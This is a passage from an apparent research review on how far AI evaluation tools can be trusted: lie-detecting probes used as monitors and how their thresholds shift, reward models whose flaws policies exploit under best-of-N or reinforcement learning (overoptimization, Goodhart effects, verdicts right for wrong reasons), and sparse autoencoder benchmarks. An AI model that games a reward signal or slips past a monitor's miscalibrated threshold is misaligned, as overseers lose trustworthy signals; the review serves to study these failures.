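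A probe can also fail as an alarm even though it still ranks examples well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AUROC measures only the order of the scores, and that a threshold chosen on familiar data doesn't mean the same thing on unfamiliar data. Suppose honest answers score 0 on average and lies score 2, both in bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that goes off above 1 catches 84% of lies and flags 16% of honest answers. If every score rises by 1 on new data, the alarm catches 98% of lies but flags half of the honest answers. If every score falls by 1, it misses half of the lies. The AUROC is 92% in all three cases.

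Causal evidence doesn't remove this problem. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention that changes refusal under the tested conditions may not work against new ways of tricking the model. A monitor most needs labelled examples of spontaneous behaviour from its intended setting, and a threshold checked on those examples.

An auditor who says that a model knew it was lying must show that the probe tracks the model's belief, which requires cases where belief and fact differ, and that the belief affected the output, which requires an intervention. Showing that the probe works well as a monitor is not enough. If the probe does not flag a lie, that is weak evidence of honesty unless the probe has already detected similar lies.

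## Does an accurate reward model stand in well for human judgement?

A monitor only scores a model's responses, whereas a reward model's scores are used to train the model. Training shifts the model's responses towards whatever scores highly, and they may soon look unlike those in the reward model's test set. A reward model can therefore match human judges closely in testing and still train a model whose responses those judges would dislike.

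### Fitting scores to preferences

Developers show judges a prompt with two responses and record which response they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, gives each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(judges prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training penalty is the cross-entropy against the judges' choice, so it is 0.313 if they chose A and 1.313 if they chose B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

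A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so it already measures fidelity to the judges. It does not establish how good the policy will be. The policy is the language model that developers optimize against the reward model, either by best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

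Asking people to rate the policy's responses is an obvious test, but as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so judges will tend to overlook the same flaws in both.

People also disagree about which response is better. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a reward model that gives each response a single score can agree with at most 60% of them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of generally good responses, with only one response in each pair meeting a particular user's criteria. The best reward model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose that response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. It received no information about the user, so it could choose correctly only when the user wanted what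 most people want.

### A rare flaw in best-of-100

Suppose two reward models, A and B, each misrank 10% of random pairs of a policy's responses. A misranks only responses of nearly equal quality. B makes errors like these too, but it also gives its top score to a seriously flawed response, such as a confident answer that cites an invented source. The policy writes such a response 1% of the time.

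A random pair contains exactly one flawed response with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%, so the flaw causes only about 2 of B's 10 points of error. But in best-of-N sampling, B selects the flaw whenever at least one of the N responses has it:

probability of selecting the flaw = 1 − 0.99^N

This probability is 15% for N = 16, 63% for N = 100 and over 99.99% for N = 1,000. Reward model A has the same accuracy but always selects a response nearly as good as the best of the N.

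Correcting all of B's other errors would raise its accuracy to 98% but leave the 63% unchanged. The 98% accurate reward model would then be much worse for best-of-100 sampling than the 90% accurate one. A tester would find the flaw quickly by looking at the highest-scoring responses but might miss it by looking at random pairs.

### Low average error and high regret

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It measures a reward model's error as ε², the average squared gap between the model's scores and the true rewards on responses sampled from the original policy. Regret is how far the chosen response falls short, on average, of a better comparison policy's responses in true reward.

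Best-of-N sampling can make a response up to N times as likely, so an average squared error of ε² on the original policy's responses can grow to as much as N × ε² on the selected ones. If reward model B is exactly right except that it scores the flawed response 1 instead of 0, then ε² is 0.01, but best-of-100 sampling makes the flaw 63 times as common.

Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that

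regret ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²)

C measures how rarely the original policy writes the responses that the better policy would give. If the better policy always gave a response that the original writes 1% of the time, C would be 100. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because scoring errors are more likely to affect which response is chosen. For any large enough N, there are cases where regret actually is about as large as the second term, up to a logarithmic factor.

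Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that limits how strongly it favours high scores. With best-of-N sampling, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N increased, but their method avoided the fall. No method can fully make up for a flawed reward model, though, because in some cases every method has a regret of at least ¼ × √(C × ε²), which is 0.25 when C is 100 and ε² is 0.01. A small average error is therefore not enough if the original policy seldom produces the best responses.

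Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimizing against a learned reward as a distribution shift, after which scores that were accurate on the training data may become inaccurate.

### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this effect. Human ratings at every stage of optimization would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

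The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' own scores suggested continued improvement. Gao and colleagues described the gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or roughly best-of-150, and the gains would be gone by d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

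Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimization. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, so fidelity on held-out pairs may have predicted fidelity under heavy optimization fairly well here. But the gold model and the small ones had the same architecture, and the experiment couldn't measure any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

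Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. For each extra unit of KL divergence to be worth using, developers would need about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Curves based on √(ln M) fitted the peak gold scores well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though for the smallest reward model ln M fitted about equally well.

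Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

### Perfect rankings that train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes good and bad responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank every pair correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

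*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about 14 times as high for the first reward model. Multiplying that model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but rescaling helps less when most of a reward model's range is taken up by responses that the policy almost never produces.

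Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the true rewards in their main experiment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They normalized all the scores to a common scale. The table shows four of the six models.

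| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on dataset responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The artificial sixth model partly explains the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

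The less accurate reward models' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and could even fall. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the order of the scores matters.

The table also shows how much accuracy depends on the test responses. Of the five trained reward models, the one trained only on dataset responses was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's own responses, which it has to score while the policy is being trained.

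### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score can even speed up learning. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the policy's internal score for each response grows at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy writes them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The best response's probability then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre one's grows at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, over 17 times as fast. The policy may come to write little besides the mediocre response, and further learning is then very slow because the average reward is already close to 0.8. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its probability no longer grows and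 the policy moves straight towards the best response.

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training:

- Harmful errors include a top score for a bad response, and a middling score for a bad response that the policy writes often, since it may get stuck there.
- Harmless errors include a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, and a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes.
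- Beneficial errors include a low score for a common but mediocre response.

A reward model's errors on rare responses are harmless only for a limited amount of training. They can also do harm in best-of-N sampling with a large N, which picks out rare responses with high scores.

The same reasoning applies to rewards that a program calculates. In one experiment, a small language model had to follow two instructions at once. When it earned half a point for each, it sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward for following both could teach it both.

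Shang and colleagues then changed the definition of accuracy so that a misranking doesn't count if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They used 13 reward models to train each of four language models, again with ArmoRM supplying the true rewards. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative.

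### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split experts' comments on pairs of responses into separate points, and asked each model for a fixed number of reasons. Another language model then matched the reasons to the experts' points, with each reason matching at most one point. Rationale consistency is the share of the experts' points that were matched.

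In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two sets for four reasons, including that the first set left out the name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four. Those o3-mini gave matched none; they were that the second set used emoji and had a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add the heading without shortening the text.

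Across the full test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. A low score doesn't prove bad judgement, since a model may have good reasons that the experts didn't mention. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what produced its verdict, as in the unfaithful reasoning from the previous section. Wang and colleagues call accurate verdicts with low rationale consistency "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its goals, but their results show shortcuts, which don't require concealment.

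Their training experiment is stronger evidence that reasons matter. Rewarding a model for correct verdicts alone lowered its rationale consistency. They then rewarded correct verdicts more the better the reasons matched the experts', still giving nothing for wrong verdicts, and rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. The resulting reward model also beat one trained on verdicts alone by 3 and 7 points on two accuracy tests, and using it to train a policy improved creative writing by 7%.

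### When accuracy predicts the outcome

Whether accuracy predicts how good the policy will be depends on the optimization method and on which reward models researchers compare.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Correlation between accuracy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 (Spearman) |
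| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning, one pass | −0.28 (Pearson) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the human judges for the other nine. Accuracy predicted results fairly well, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still differ considerably. The ten models differed mainly in label noise, so accuracy probably predicted results better here than it would among reward models from different developers.

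For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs were those in which the better response was already among the best available. This makes sense, because training pushes the policy towards such responses. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark in which reward models usually have to pick the one good response out of four. Most of its labels record whether a response is correct or follows instructions, not which response people liked, so a high score is closer to accuracy in the ordinary sense. The 0.87 correlation is with average performance on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Best-of-16 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of 1.8, compared with 10.0 for the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues. A flaw that appears in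 1% of responses could appear in at most 15% of the selected ones.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The policy, Tulu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Low reward model benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But among reward models well matched to the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a version trained directly on the preference pairs (60.3).

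A mismatch between the reward model and the policy had a large effect. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy even when they had top benchmark scores, although both models descend from the same Llama 3.1 base. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than simply download that reward model for reinforcement learning.

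## Do sparse autoencoder reconstructions preserve the model?

Unlike a reward model, whose target is human judgement, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an activation as its target. The model being studied computes activations for every token anyway, so researchers can easily measure an SAE's fidelity on millions of tokens. However, one of the most common measures they use actually measures accuracy on the task.

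### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE converts an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, then adds up the features' directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step is called the encoder and the second the decoder, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, but only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, and some designs also penalize the sum of the strengths.

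Suppose an activation h is (3, 4). A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 rebuilds it exactly. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 3 and 4 also rebuild it exactly. Because both reconstructions are perfect, reconstruction error can't show which features the model uses. The first version is sparser, but that doesn't prove that the model's later layers use (0.6, 0.8) as a single feature.

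### Four scores for a reconstruction

The first score compares activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

The other three require running the model with ĥ in place of h. Write CE for cross-entropy:

change in cross-entropy = CE with ĥ − CE with h

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with ĥ − CE with h) / (CE with zeros − CE with h)

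KL = the average KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities to those with ĥ

"CE with zeros" is the cross-entropy after someone replaces the whole activation with zeros, which usually ruins the model's predictions.

Explained variance measures fidelity to the activation, and KL measures fidelity to the model's outputs. Loss recovered is calculated from three task scores: the model's cross-entropy on the actual next token with the original activation, with the reconstruction, and with zeros. Suppose cross-entropy is 3.0 with the original activation and 9.0 with zeros. A reconstruction that gives 3.3 scores 1 − 0.3/6.0 = 0.95, and one that gives 2.8 scores 1 + 0.2/6.0 = 1.03. Both reconstructions changed the model, but the second scores higher because its change happened to improve the predictions. A perfect reconstruction would score exactly 1, so a score above 1 can't be measuring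 fidelity.

The scale also makes reconstructions look better than they are, because a model with a zeroed layer performs so badly. In this example, a score of 0.95 means the model gives the right token about 26% less probability than before, as a geometric average.

Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5.

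| | First position | Second position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token, original | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Probability of the right token, with ĥ | 0.8 | 0.3125 | |
| Change in cross-entropy | −0.47 | +0.47 | 0 |
| KL | 0.223 | 0.076 | 0.149 |

The average cross-entropy is unchanged, so loss recovered is exactly 1, even though both predictions changed substantially. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out.

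### A reconstruction that predicts better than the model

A real SAE has scored above 1. Most SAEs reconstruct a single layer, but different tokens may depend most on different layers, so *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) picks one layer for each token. It uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each layer's activation supports the next token, then reconstructs only the activation with the highest estimate. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, with 64 active features per token.

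| SAE | Change in cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| TopK, one fixed layer | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE, which learns to choose layers for better reconstruction | +0.11 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder retrained to reduce KL | +0.07 | 98 |

ScopeSAE had a loss-recovered score of 1.03, and none of the rival SAEs reached 1. But the KL divergence from the original model's outputs was more than four times as large with ScopeSAE as with the TopK SAE. The KL figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for TopK.

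Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to ScopeSAE discarding material that interferes with the prediction. They split its reconstruction error into a part along the gradient, which directly affects the prediction, and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back raised cross-entropy by 0.33, more than enough to cancel the gain.

The last row of the table comes from a further experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained the decoder with an added penalty on KL. The KL fell by 80% and the improvement in cross-entropy disappeared. They take this as support for their explanation, but almost any explanation would predict it, because a reconstruction with a KL of zero gives the same outputs as the original model and therefore the same cross-entropy. The experiment shows more clearly that ScopeSAE's better task score depended on departing from the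 model.

ScopeSAE chose layers using the actual next token, which is the answer the model has to predict, so its gain could have come from leakage. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a version that chose layers using the model's own most likely token. Cross-entropy still fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 in the original version, so leakage didn't explain the gain. Applying the same rule to ordinary SAEs, one for each layer, raised cross-entropy by 0.081, so choosing layers wasn't enough by itself.

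The average change in cross-entropy, −0.197, again combined opposite changes. Cross-entropy fell by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top prediction was right and rose by 0.144 on the rest. The model must therefore have been right on about 59% of tokens, which contributed a fall of 0.26 to the average, while the rest contributed a rise of 0.06. ScopeSAE made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. Lowering the model's temperature would do something similar, so it would be a useful comparison. An auditor who studied the model through these reconstructions would see a more confident model than the one people use.

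### Errors that explained variance misses

Explained variance counts an error by its size, in whatever direction it lies. That can hide a great deal when activations vary mostly along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, one direction accounts for all but about 0.11% of the variance. It comes from a few huge values that the model uses to manage attention. Their SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly and missed 33% of the variance in all the others combined, so

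explained variance = 1 − 0.33 × 0.0011 = 99.96%

Most of what a researcher would want to read from the activation is presumably in the part that the SAE reconstructs poorly. To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this reduced the SAE's damage to the models' predictions by up to 44%.

Errors of the same size can also have very different effects on the output. In an early experiment on GPT-2, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions increased KL divergence and cross-entropy about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. The SAEs seemed to lose information that was especially important to the model's output.

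Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the random points were an unfair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, including many that hardly affect the model. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the original activation along the difference between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. They also tried the difference between two real activations. These errors generally had effects much closer to the SAE's, and nearly the same at layer 6, though the comparison varied between layers. The SAE's errors therefore look about as harmful as other realistic errors of the same size.

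SAE errors are partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, can be predicted linearly from the original activation. Larger SAEs also reconstruct poorly mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so an auditor who uses a larger SAE to check a smaller one may find that both have the same blind spots.

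Researchers can train an SAE to match the model's outputs directly by minimising KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim note that these "end-to-end" SAEs tend to have low KL divergence but reconstruct the activation poorly, and may produce the same outputs through different computations in the later layers.

### Equal error, different information

Two reconstructions can have identical error and sparsity but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* for linear readouts, which are linear probes that predict a number. Each readout is trained from scratch on the activations it reads, with a penalty on large weights.

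The proof needs only two inputs, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), while reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per input. We then train a readout on each set of activations, with a suitable penalty, to give 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Its output for the first input is 0.50 on the original activations, 0.69 on A and 0.50 on B, so only B preserves this readout. If the targets are swapped, only A preserves it.

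Deshpande then added a term to SAE training that penalises changes in readouts, and tested it on three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2. The term reduced the average distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%, with no loss in reconstruction quality. About two-thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved, but roughly one in ten clearly got worse.

These SAEs also kept the model's outputs on ordinary web text slightly closer to the original, with KL 1% to 3% lower than with the standard SAEs. But in all three pairs, they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on a test of choosing the right name to complete prompts like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". A low average KL on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE preserves a particular skill. An auditor who cares about one behaviour should measure KL on prompts that bring it out.

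SAEs with better reconstruction can also perform worse on a task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for a fine-tuned language model had lower reconstruction error and fewer active features than SAEs for the base model, but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. Some of that gap may come from the language models rather than their SAEs.

### Do SAEs find the model's own features?

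Researchers mostly want the features an SAE learns, and train it to reconstruct activations in order to find them. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave every SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at a time.

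In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

The SAEs could do this because they found the common features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. Missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 activations barely lowers explained variance. Someone using an SAE to look for a rare and dangerous behaviour would depend on the features the SAE is most likely to miss.

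Sparse autoencoders can miss features even when every feature is equally common. In that setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, to compare ordinary SAEs with ones in which they fixed some components at random values and trained only the rest. If the standard tests detect learned features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher on them. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

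| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The third column covers concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, for which guessing would be 50% accurate. The last column shows whether changing feature strengths can, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language people speak there. In a fourth test, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88%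 accurate for the one whose decoder stayed close to its random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result slightly when they describe the partly random SAEs as matching the trained ones. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAEs always explained significantly more variance. They were also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of them and at editing facts in 20.

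The best of the partly random SAEs wasn't very random. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles), so a direction could still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that started at right angles to it. A stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with such a feature, lowered explained variance to 69.1%, but the scores for detecting concepts and editing facts fell only to 63.7% and 0.681. Most of an SAE's score on those two tests therefore doesn't require its directions to align with the model's features.

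Fidelity to the model's outputs wasn't a reliable sign of learned features either. The SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random initialization did about as well on cross-entropy and KL divergence as fully trained older ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Another check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the open Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The random copies can't have learned any concepts, yet in many settings their SAE features got similar scores for automated descriptions, and the SAEs reconstructed the copies' activations about as well. As a control, the researchers replaced the trained model's token inputs with fresh random noise, and the description scores dropped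 to near chance.

A random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can find features such as "the word 'the'" even without training. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be describing a random network faithfully, since preserving the structure of the text is a simple form of computation. But a high description score on a trained model could also come from this preserved structure, rather than from anything the model learned.

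Another measure, the variety of tokens each feature responds to, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the random models, each feature tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as expected of features for abstract concepts. Loss recovered did not distinguish the models, because a random model predicts so badly that replacing its activations barely changes its loss.

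Tests of usefulness can also separate trained models from random ones. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, 2026) trained SAEs on BiomedParse, which analyses medical scans, and on a copy with random weights. The best SAEs explained 94.1% of the variance for the real model and 91.5% for the random one. But the random model's features identified anatomy with an AUROC of only 61% to 65%, while the real model's best features reached about 82%, which is 90.2% of the 90.7% reached with the full activations. This is good evidence that the real model contains anatomical information and that the SAE keeps much of it, but weaker evidence that the individual features are the model's own. Any reasonable compression of the real model's activations would probably do better than a compression of the random model's.

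### Would another SAE find the same features?

If features belong to the model, SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) report that two such SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

The missing features may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and found that many features were stable, reappearing in nearly all the other SAEs. A smaller group of unstable features reappeared in almost none, and few features fell in between. Stable features often represented phrases or broader meanings, while unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction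 and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. So the SAEs seem to capture the same structure there but divide it up differently, as with the two ways of rebuilding (3, 4).

Delisle and Tan found a serious exception when they ranked features by how much deleting each one raised cross-entropy. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features did not reappear in another SAE, compared with 27 of 50 chosen at random. The top features together reconstructed a single dominant direction, and each SAE used a different set of features to do so. In the affected models, removing that direction before training the SAEs raised the share of top-50 features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

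The two results are compatible because the features that rebuild the dominant direction are only about 1% of the total. But researchers often look at those top-ranked features when they trace how a model reached an answer. Without the correction, they could base an explanation on features that another training run wouldn't produce.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, includes most of the scores that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking scores as SAEs trained, and checking some tests against artificial data with known features.

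Two tests failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to it are deleted. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one class harms probes for other classes. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores on both fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With many deletions, SAEs that had recovered the true features less well also scored higher on Spurious Correlation Removal. Chanin advises against using either test.

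The others were noisier than researchers had assumed. The table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing facts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
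| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The version with 113 datasets, called sae-probes, was the most reliable test overall, but Korznikov and colleagues used the version with five. On that version, their fully trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the one with random decoder directions. That is less than the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference between single runs, although they averaged three. Their result is strong evidence that this test can't be used to certify an SAE's features. It is weaker evidence that the two SAEs were equally good, since a real difference could have gone undetected.

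Chanin also compared four versions of one SAE design, training each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be poor evidence of real features.

### What the defenders say

Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs", and note that they did not test transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding an activation. Their random baselines give new designs a specific standard to beat. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that training does help. Its trained SAEs for an image model reconstructed every layer tested better than SAEs with random decoders, while using fewer active features.

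SAE features also compare well with a model's individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features were significantly easier to interpret and responded to more specific things. This is a good reason to use features rather than neurons to interpret a model, but features from partly random SAEs might well have done better than neurons too.

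The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a broader defence of SAEs. It grants that they may be less effective than simpler methods at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, such as detecting a known kind of harmful request. But it argues that the negative results come from such tasks, and that SAEs are much more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

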